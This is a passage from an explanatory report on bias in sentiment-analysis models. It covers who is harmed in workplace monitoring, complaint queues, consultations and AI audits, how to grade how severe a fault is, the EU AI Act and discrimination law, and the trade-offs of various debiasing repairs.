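**Public consultations.** Officials may care more about the number of objections than the average score. Suppose 1,000 second-language speakers and 1,000 native speakers respond to a plan, and 400 in each group object. If the model misses 30% of the objections from second-language speakers and 10% of those from native speakers, officials will count 280 and 360. They could wrongly conclude that second-language speakers mind the plan less, and give their objections less weight.

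With product reviews, the loss can fall on the seller. A website might, for example, rank restaurants by the sentiment of their reviews. If 30% of a Turkish restaurant's reviews contain the word "Turkish", and the model takes 0.4 points off each of them, the restaurant's average falls by 0.12. If many restaurants have nearly the same average, that could move it down several pages. A site with star ratings can avoid the problem by ranking on those instead. The direction of the error may also depend on the model, since the tests on Asian and Western cultural terms, including food, found different patterns in American and Chinese models.

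The fault is hardest to detect when the researcher wants to know what people think about the group itself. If posts about immigrants get low scores, the writers may dislike immigrants or the model may have learned to score the word "immigrant" as negative. The average score doesn't show which, so the researcher would have to replace the word and score the posts again, as Venkit and colleagues did with disability terms.

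### Audits of other AI systems

Researchers face the same problem when they use sentiment models to audit language models. They ask a language model to write about different groups, score the sentiment of the results, and treat a difference between groups as evidence that the language model is biased. A fault in the sentiment model can create such a difference or hide a real one.

When a language model is audited with a biased sentiment tool, the bias can affect anyone the model later describes, because a company may choose a model for its audit results and a developer may retrain one to improve them. If the tool gives text a lower score for containing the word "blind", the easiest way for a developer to improve the results might be to make the model mention blind people less often, which would make them less visible.

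*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of scoring tool can matter. In the main experiments, the researchers asked eleven language models to judge descriptions of people, for instance as job applicants or tenants. For comparison, they also gave the models the openings of Wikipedia texts about various groups, had them continue each opening ten times, and scored the continuations with three tools.

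One tool was VADER, which uses a word list to rate sentiment from −1 to 1. Another measured "regard", which is meant to capture how much respect a text shows for a group, and the third measured toxicity. Sentiment and regard scores can differ. According to *Dialect vs Demographics*, sentiment tools often rate "The man worked as a pimp" as neutral, while the regard tool rates it as negative because of the stigma attached to the job.

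| Average for the eleven language models | Atheism compared with Christianity | African Americans compared with European Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.04 to 0.24 lower | 0.01 to 0.03 higher |
| Regard | 0.72 to 1.02 lower | From 0.03 lower to 0.03 higher |
| Toxicity | Lower for all eleven | Higher for all eleven |

The texts in each column are the same, but the conclusions would be quite different. Text about African Americans was slightly more positive and also more toxic. An auditor who used only VADER might have reported that the language models favoured African Americans.

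For every language model, the regard gap for atheism was at least four times as large as the sentiment gap. Some of this may be a real difference that VADER missed, because the tools measure different things. But there are several reasons to suspect that the regard tool produced much of it.

Its developers trained it on text about gender, sexual orientation and race, but not religion, so Weeber and colleagues urge caution about the religious results. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (2025) adds that the original training sentences all followed templates, such as "XYZ was regarded as", which makes the tool difficult to apply to realistic text. An encyclopedia can hardly explain atheism without phrases like "absence of belief" or "rejects the existence of gods". A tool trained on sentences about people might treat "absence" and "rejects"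 as signs of disrespect.

The Wikipedia openings could also be responsible for the gap. Weeber and colleagues used openings on different topics instead of swapping "Christianity" for "atheism" in one text, so a language model could write a more negative continuation just by staying on the subject. All eleven language models had a large gap, which would make sense if the openings or the scoring tool caused it, though the models may also have learned the same prejudice from similar training data.

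The lower toxicity scores are weak evidence against open hostility to atheists, since an insulting text would usually score as more toxic. They don't rule out polite disapproval. The published averages can't show exactly how much of the gap comes from each source, but it would be unwise to attribute most of it to the language models.

An auditor could test the regard tool on pairs of sentences such as "My neighbour is an atheist and works at the library" and the same sentence with "a Christian". If the tool scored the first 0.6 points lower on average over many such pairs, its own bias could explain much of a gap of about 0.8 in the language models' texts. Subtracting 0.6 would give only a rough estimate of the models' share, because the tool might react differently to longer texts.

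*Dialect vs Demographics* instead subtracts the negative-regard score of the original Wikipedia text from that of the language model's version. This removes the effect of a negative subject, such as a war, and much of the scoring tool's bias if that bias affects both texts equally. It would also hide any prejudice that the language model had copied from Wikipedia, so an auditor should report the scores before subtraction too.

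The same concern applies to audits that use VADER. *AccessEval* (2025) used VADER, the regard tool and a language model acting as a judge to measure disability bias in language models. In the 2023 test, VADER scored sentences with clinical disability terms 0.25 points lower, so a language model that gave a deaf person good advice could get a lower score for mentioning "hearing loss". The language model judge is a useful check because it assesses whether an answer is relevant, complete, accurate and clear.

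Cut-offs can magnify such an effect. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) counts a text as negative if VADER scores it at −0.5 or lower. A text at −0.3 is therefore neutral, but a clinical term that lowered its score by 0.25 would make it negative. The researchers limited their regard scores to gender and race because those were the groups in the tool's training data, a sensible precaution given the atheism result.

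For sexual orientation, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* found that VADER scored short phrases about minorities 0.054 points lower. If an audit found a gap of 0.06 in similarly short texts, VADER's own bias could account for nearly all of it, a problem the survey calls "metric-induced bias". The regard tool, which had at least some training on sexual orientation, gave scores that varied less across groups in the same comparison, so it isn't always the worse choice.

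Some evidence suggests that the choice of sentiment tool doesn't always change an audit's conclusion. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) acknowledges that sentiment models can be biased, so it repeats part of its audit with VADER in place of a neural model. Claude 4's score for treating genders equally in sentiment was 0.830 with the neural model and 0.828 with VADER, and the ranking of language models stayed broadly the same. This is reassuring about the ranking, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both tools share, such as scoring text with a particular pronoun too low.

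Changing the whole test seems to matter more. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten audit methods on ten leading language models and found that the methods gave conflicting results about which models were more biased. A company that wants the least biased model should be wary of relying on any single method.

Better scoring tools would help. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation* presents a new regard model trained on real web text, with up to 50,000 sentences for each identity keyword. A language model labelled the sentences, which was much cheaper than paying people to do it. But any prejudice in those labels would pass into the regard model, and an auditor could then measure one language model's bias with a tool that had inherited bias from another.

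### The applications compared

The table separates what researchers have documented or measured from the harms that remain plausible but unmeasured in the studies above.

| Application | What the score can decide | Who bears the cost | Most serious fault | Documented or measured | Feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff monitoring | Pay and performance ratings | Agents, including those whose customers use a dialect | Consistent errors linked to accent or dialect | Widespread recording in UK telecoms and finance; union accounts of effects on pay | Lower scores for neurodiverse staff or staff with certain accents |
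| Hiring | Who reaches the next stage | Applicants | One misread interview, repeated across employers | Language models mark down hedging; about half show no significant bias against missing articles | Unequal rejection because of tone or accent |
| Customer complaints | Speed of reply and choice of team | Customers | Missed complaints | False anger in tweets in African American English | Longer waits or worse treatment for some groups |
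| Mental-health screening | Who gets a call or a referral | People in distress | Missed distress | Sadness missed more often in tweets in African American English | People going without care |
| Moderation and ranking | Who sees a post | People who mention their own group or use a dialect | Low scores for identity terms or harmless swearing | Unequal toxicity scores; false disgust in dialect tweets | Platforms hiding a group's own speech |
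| Opinion research, consultations and reviews | Reported differences, spending and sales | Whole communities, and some businesses | Consistent gaps between groups | More predicted anger in Black neighbourhoods, with the models partly suspect | Money or attention going to the wrong place |
| Audits of other AI systems | Which language model a company buys or how a developer retrains it | Groups that language models describe | Gaps in the scoring tool itself | Different tools give conflicting results on the same texts | Developers fixing the wrong bias or missing a real one |

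## Judging severity and choosing a response

A company that has traced a fault from its sentiment model to a lost bonus or a late reply still has to decide how much the fault matters. The broadband provider probably can't repair its report, queue and bonus scheme at once, so it needs a way to decide which to repair first. It then has to choose a repair, and some of the obvious ones hurt the people the company wants to help.

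### What makes a fault more severe

The size of the loss usually matters most. Losing a £600 bonus is worse than hearing a day late about a slow router. But the provider should consider the worst plausible loss as well as the typical one, because one of the customers who wait an extra day may have an emergency alarm that works over the broadband line.

Severity also depends on how many people a fault harms and how often it harms the same people. A fault that delays 300 customers once each is probably less serious than one that delays the same 30 customers ten times each.

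Some losses are easy to reverse. An employer can make up for a missed bonus with back pay, but a broadband provider can't undo a week that a customer spent without service.

A fault tends to last longer if the people it harms can't see or contest the score. Mehmet sees his average every quarter and can ask for a review, though he might have to compare scores with Martin before he suspected that his name was the problem. In the call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied, unclear scoring criteria left agents unsure why they had lost points or how to put it right. The second-language customer is even less able to contest a score, because nobody has told them it exists.

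The same loss can also do more harm to a group that is already worse off. For example, customers who struggle with English may have given up on the phone line before they wrote. Finally, the provider should ask who sees the output, because that makes little difference to the harm of a lost bonus but greatly affects what people come to believe about Turkish staff.

All six criteria apply to representational harm, though some change meaning. The group loses standing, so the provider has to ask how demeaning the message is and what people might do if they believed it. The number affected includes Turkish staff whose names never appear in the report. Withdrawing a chart doesn't undo the beliefs it created, and the group can rarely contest a chart that only managers see. Prior disadvantage matters especially here because people more readily believe a chart that matches an old stereotype.

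The six criteria work better as a list of things to ask about, with danger to someone's life or livelihood outranking the rest, than as marks from 1 to 5 to be averaged. For example, a counselling service's screening tool that sometimes misses a suicidal message might get a 5 for what people can lose and a 1 on the other five criteria, for an average of about 1.7. A mildly insulting chart that gets a 2 on all six would average 2 and count as the worse fault.

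### Grading the three uses

Suppose the queue delays 120 second-language customers a month by two days each. The bonus is £600 a quarter, and Mehmet, Ayşe and Emre all miss it because of the score gap. The monthly report includes the page listing agents with many low-scoring messages.

| | Report with the page of agents | Complaints queue | Bonus scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can lose | Their managers' good opinion | Two days, occasionally much more | £600 a quarter |
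| Who loses | Turkish staff in general | 120 customers a month | Three agents |
| Can the company undo it? | Only partly | No | Yes, with back pay |
| Can they see and contest it? | Usually not | No | They see the average but not the cause |
| Is the group already worse off? | Often | Often | Often |
| Who sees the output? | Forty managers | Almost nobody | The agent and one manager |

The queue and the bonus scheme look serious, and the page of agents looks moderately serious. The original report gives only an overall average, so it looks hardly serious at all.

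Two sensible people could still disagree about whether to repair the queue or the bonus scheme first. Over a quarter, customers wait a total of 720 days because of the queue (120 × 2 × 3), and the bonus scheme costs the agents £1,800. The two losses are equal if each day of waiting counts as a £2.50 loss. Someone who considers the wait a £1-a-day nuisance would start with the bonuses, while someone who has tried to work from home without broadband might say £5 and start with the queue. A third person could reject the calculation because they think no number of small delays adds up to taking £600 from an employee. Knowing how many of the 120 customers had no connection would help, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement.

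Assessors could also disagree about whether prior disadvantage makes a fault more severe. If the model had taken the same points off messages about Martin, and he had lost the £600 instead, one assessor would call the two faults equally severe, because either man would lose the same amount for no good reason. Another would say that Mehmet's case is worse, because a Turkish name is more likely to count against him elsewhere, such as when he looks for a flat. The second view seems right for deciding which fault to repair first, but it doesn't justify leaving Martin unpaid.

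The page of agents is the hardest case to grade, because nobody knows what the forty managers concluded from it. It is also the easiest to deal with, because the provider can delete it right away without first deciding how severe the harm is.

### Voices and transcripts under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, also grades systems by their use. It bans a few uses, imposes duties on others it calls "high-risk", and places few or no duties on most of the rest. A sentiment model's grade depends on what a company does with its scores and whether the model analyzes voice or text.

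The EU AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data comes from technical processing of someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of typing. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

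*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that same month, limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, which leaves out sentiment analysis of written text. A call centre breaks the ban if it uses voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but not if it tracks customers' anger, for instance to help staff deal with angry callers. It may analyse employees' voices for their own training, provided that the results aren't shared with HR and can't affect the employees' assessment or promotion. The ban also protects job applicants. Employers can't avoid it by calling anger an "attitude", and a program for detecting burnout doesn't qualify for the medical exception.

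One recorded call can therefore fall under different rules.

| | Software analyses the sound of the voice | Software scores a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's side, to set pay | Banned | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| The customer's side, to help the agent respond | Allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Allowed, usually without high-risk duties |

The top right cell is less certain than it looks. The Commission's example of permitted text analysis concerns the style or tone of an article, which is quite different from an employee's speech. Blueskeye's *Hot take transcripts are biometric data according to the EU AI Act*, a blog post by a software vendor, argues that a transcript preserves much of the information in a voice and can reveal how someone behaves. If a court agreed, the ban could cover transcripts too. A vendor's blog post is weak authority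 against the Commission, but software must process a voice to produce the transcript. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is also unclear whether the ban covers a tool whose main purpose is to transcribe meetings but which can also infer emotions. The guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

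Data protection law may cover some of what the ban leaves out. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data, not biometric data. A transcript of a named employee's call is also personal data, so similar objections could apply.

Losing £600 harms an agent equally whether the software worked from sound or from text. The distinction still has some basis, because people can choose their words more easily than their tone of voice. The Act's preamble also cites serious doubts about the science of reading emotions, whose expression varies between cultures and even within one person. But those doubts apply at least partly to text as well, as the tweets in African American English showed.

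### High-risk uses at work

The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that employers use to manage staff. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the staff-management examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include tools that determine pay, assess performance or monitor behaviour. In the EU, the provider's bonus scheme would almost certainly count as high-risk.

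Two possible ways to avoid the high-risk classification seem unavailable. The Act exempts some lower-risk systems on the list, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, which includes evaluating their performance at work. Having a manager approve each payment doesn't help either. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*, human involvement has no effect on the classification, although the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

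These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then have to comply only if they are substantially modified later, though systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. This could discourage companies from fixing a biased scoring system, because rebuilding it to remove the bias might bring them under rules they could otherwise avoid.

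The Act's grades only partly match the severity criteria. It grades the bonus scheme as serious and would probably count the page of agents as performance monitoring. But the complaints queue, which scores customers' written messages, doesn't appear to be on the high-risk list, even though it harms the most people and those people are the least likely to find out. Because the list names kinds of use in advance, companies can know which rules apply to them before anything goes wrong, but the grade can't change with the number of people a particular fault harms.

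### Discrimination law in Britain and the United States

Pannini and Benassi, who call for stricter rules on human oversight, note that Britain has no AI-specific legislation. The Equality Act 2010 still applies to employers and to companies that serve the public, whatever software they use. Paying Mehmet less because a model reacts to his Turkish name could be direct race discrimination, which doesn't require a hostile motive and can't be justified by business need.

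The queue is more likely to involve indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone disadvantages people of some national origins. The provider could defend the queue as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reaching urgent cases quickly. This defence would be weaker if the provider knew about the fault and could fix it cheaply.

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment, so it could help Mehmet but not the customers. Mehmet wouldn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, because the law also forbids practices that have an unjustified "disparate impact" on a group. He would need evidence of that impact, though, and data on only three agents would be weak statistical evidence. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it can't repeal the statute, and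 workers can still bring their own claims.

Neither law does much about representational harm alone. Except in cases of harassment, a manager who comes to think less of Turkish staff generally breaks no law until that belief affects how the manager treats someone.

### Who has to do the assessing

The company that makes a sentiment model can't know that one buyer will pay bonuses at an average score of 4, and that buyer usually can't see whether the training data included text by people who write English as a second language. Each can easily assume that the other has checked. If the company tests 40 American first names and advertises that it found no significant bias, a buyer in Leeds might think the result covers the name Mehmet, which wasn't in the test.

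It makes sense to divide the work between the model's maker and its buyer according to what each knows. The maker should report how it trained the model, which groups and dialects it tested, the error rates for each, and which uses it advises against. It should also warn buyers before it changes the model. The buyer should test the model on its own messages and its own staff's names, and then judge severity, because only the buyer knows how much harm a lost bonus or a late reply would do. The buyer should ask about the maker's testing before signing the contract, while the maker still wants the sale. If the maker won't answer, the buyer has a good reason not to use the model in decisions about pay.

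The AI Act similarly divides duties between "providers", who develop systems, and "deployers", who use them. The ban on inferring emotions at work applies to both. A company that puts a general-purpose tool to a high-risk use also legally becomes the provider. The provider's duties then fall on the company that knows how the tool is used, but some of them concern training data, which that company may be unable to inspect without the original developer's help.

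Testing for bias can also require sensitive facts about people, such as their ethnicity or disability. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had a legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus extends that basis to more companies, but they may use the data only when strictly necessary and must first consider non-sensitive or synthetic data. Swapping names in invented sentences easily meets that condition, but measuring errors for deaf customers might require knowing who is deaf. As Orrick notes, the amendment doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

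Staff and customers know things that neither company does. For example, an agent may know that customers from one town sound furious when they are joking. Pannini and Benassi found that employers often consulted worker representatives only after deciding to adopt the software, which left them little influence over how it affected pay or discipline. The provider should have consulted staff and customers before it chose the cut-off for the bonus scheme.

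### Matching the response to the fault

A good repair for a score gap may do nothing for a reliability gap.

| Fault | Response to try | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The model reacts to names or identity terms | Retraining on swapped examples, or adversarial debiasing | It may miss groups that nobody listed |
| The model misreads how a group writes | More text from the group, with labels by people who understand it | It takes time and may not be enough |
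| Small errors decide large outcomes | A different cut-off, or a gradual rule | The errors remain |
| Occasional serious errors | Human review, with a right of appeal | Some people never learn that they could appeal |
| High stakes and no adequate test | Dropping the score | The replacement may be no fairer |

**Swapped examples.** Suppose the training data contains 1,000 reviews with the word "English", of which 300 are negative, and 100 with the word "Turkish", of which 70 are negative. A model can learn to treat "Turkish" as a sign of a negative review. To correct this, the developer copies every review, swaps the two words in the copy and keeps the label. Each word now appears in 1,100 reviews, of which 370 are negative, so the choice between the two words no longer helps the model predict the label. The method requires access to the training process, which a company that rents a model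 may not have. Someone also has to remove swaps that change a sentence's meaning, such as those in complaints about racism.

In adversarial debiasing, one part of the system detects unwanted information in the model's internal representation of a text or word, while another changes that representation until the detector fails. *Reducing sentiment polarity for demographic attributes in word embeddings using adversarial learning* (Sweeney and Najafian, 2020) applies this method to the positive or negative associations of demographic words.

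The detector can fail even when the information it was trained to find is still there. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg tried to remove demographic information about a text's author from the text's representation. By the end of training, their detector did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the same representations could still recover some of the information. Using several detectors that look for different traces reduces bias further. But Mehmet needs scores that don't change with his name, so the provider should repeat the counterfactual test instead of relying on the detector.

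This method could also widen a reliability gap. To recognise "dead helpful" as praise, a model has to detect that the writer comes from northern England, or at least writes that way. If training removes every trace of where writers come from, it may remove that clue. For dialects and second-language writing, it is better to start with labelled examples, although the study of depression in Facebook posts shows that more text from a group isn't always enough.

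A developer may also change the bias by accident. Companies often use distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, because they cost less to run. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that distillation often reduced bias, but not always. This is a reason to test again after distilling a model, and perhaps to try distillation as a remedy, but not to count on it.

The provider can limit the damage without touching the model by changing the decision rule. Instead of paying £600 to everyone who averages at least 4, it could raise the bonus steadily from nothing at 3.5 to £600 at 4.5. A gap of 0.12 would then cost an agent £72. Mehmet would lose much less than he does now, but other agents with Turkish names who comfortably clear the current cut-off might lose £72 too. The gradual rule is a good stopgap while the provider fixes the model.

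Setting a lower cut-off for agents with Turkish names would be more precise but legally risky. US law forbids employers from using different cut-offs by race or national origin on hiring and promotion tests. In Britain, an agent called Martin who narrowly missed the bonus could complain of direct discrimination. Removing the name's effect on the score avoids the problem, because every agent then faces the same rule.

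Appeals are most useful to people who can see their scores. Mehmet could ask a manager to read the messages behind his average, and the provider could offer this review whenever an agent narrowly misses the bonus. Appeals do little for second-language customers, who don't see their scores, so someone would still have to read a sample of the messages scored neutral.

### When a repair causes another harm

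The quickest way to stop a model reacting to identity terms is to make it ignore them. Google and Amazon may have done this with their sentiment tools. A study published in 2023 tested six popular tools on 29,472 template sentences about queer and non-queer people. Google's tool gave the same average score, −0.225, to sentences about a man, a straight man, a gay man and a queer man. The researchers suspected that the tool skipped a list of common terms. Less common terms still changed the average, to −0.240 for a "demisexual" man and −0.086 for a man described as "same gender loving", a term that some Black people use.

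A list of this kind protects only the groups its author thought of. It can also remove context. In Black and Latinx queer slang, "sickening" can be high praise, and a model that skips the word "queer" loses a clue that the writer means it as praise. The researchers concluded that such quick fixes often do more harm than good.

For the common terms, their own figures suggest otherwise. IBM's tool, which showed no sign of such a list, scored sentences about a man −0.340 on average and sentences about a gay man −0.540. Google's equal scores look clearly better for gay men, at least on these templates. The test didn't measure how often either tool misread real slang. It shows that a list is only a partial fix, and that a company shouldn't treat equal scores for "gay" and "straight" as evidence about everyone else.

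A list of offensive terms can also miss the cause of a bias. LIWC, a tool that counts words from a dictionary, was the only one of the six tools that gave queer people lower scores overall, yet its dictionary didn't mark any identity term as negative. LIWC measures emotion words as a share of the text. One word in four is positive in "This woman feels wonderful", but only one in six is in "This transgender lesbian woman feels wonderful". People usually have to state a minority identity to make it known, so sentences about minorities tend to be longer, which lowers the share. The fix is to change the formula.

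A score that is too high can also do harm. Google's tool rated sentences about non-binary people as less negative than those about other queer people. If a mental-health service used such scores to decide whom to call first, non-binary people could wait longer because their messages scored as less negative.

Deleting identity terms from the messages themselves would be worse than ignoring them. If the provider stripped out every word for a nationality, religion or disability before storing a message, its score gap might disappear, but so would the subject of the complaint from the customer whose engineer saw a headscarf and left. Muslim customers would become invisible in the company's records, and nobody would investigate the engineer. Filters in image generators can also erase people. When researchers asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of "transgender women", its safety filter blacked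 out one of the four images. The trans and non-binary people they consulted widely rejected simple filters. They wanted better training data, more control over the results and a say in how developers build the models.

The provider can avoid this by changing only the copy that the model scores. It could replace "Mehmet" with "the agent" in that copy, keep the original message for staff to read, and search the originals separately for complaints about discrimination.

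Conversely, a repair for unequal outcomes can damage a group's standing. To speed up its replies to second-language customers, the provider might put a "limited English" flag on their accounts. The customers would wait less, but every agent who opened their accounts would see the flag, and some would begin to talk down to them. Similarly, an analyst needs a monthly table of scores by ethnicity to check for bias, but forty managers who see that table could learn the stereotype the analyst wants to remove. The provider can limit the flag to the software that sorts the queue, and the table to the people who maintain the model.

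### Whether to score people at all

Fixing the model would not answer every objection to sentiment scores. In *The Sentiment Problem* (2023), Venkit, Srinath and colleagues examined 189 peer-reviewed papers on sentiment analysis and its uses, and argued that the field needs help from other disciplines to define sentiment. Without a definition of what a score measures, it is hard to say when the score is correct, and equal error rates don't mean much. Mehmet's average could reflect the customer's mood, the state of the router, the customer's manners or his own work, and only the last of these is a reason to pay him more. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025) reports similar criticism of emotion recognition at work, including its weak scientific basis and the difficulty of defining an emotion.

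Venkit and colleagues propose an ethics sheet, a set of questions to help practitioners use sentiment analysis fairly, which assumes that some uses are acceptable. They don't go as far as saying that nobody should use sentiment scores to judge people.

The usual reply is that people are biased too. A supervisor who samples a few calls can dislike an accent or happen to pick a bad day. According to Pannini and Benassi, scoring every call was meant to be more consistent and objective, and it also makes recurring problems and training needs easier to spot. A model also has the advantage that a tester can give it the same message a thousand times with different names, which nobody can do with a supervisor.

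This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that human judgement is fair, but it doesn't justify every use of a score. A prejudiced supervisor affects one team, which an agent may be able to leave, while a biased model scores every team in the same way. Being able to test the model helps only if somebody runs the tests and acts on the results. The company also has choices besides a model and a supervisor's opinion.

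An overall average does little harm in the monthly report, so the case for giving it up is weak. Whether to keep using the score to order the queue is a harder decision. Answering the oldest message first would treat second-language customers equally, but it would also make a customer with a dead emergency alarm wait behind people asking about their bills. The provider could keep the score in the queue if it also added a box for customers to tick when they have no service and checked a sample of the messages scored as neutral.

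Using the score is hardest to justify in the bonus scheme, because better evidence of good work is available. The provider could ask customers after each visit whether the engineer or agent solved the problem, and check the answers against its repair records. Some customers would still mark Mehmet down for his name, but if his repairs last as long as Martin's, he could use the records to appeal.
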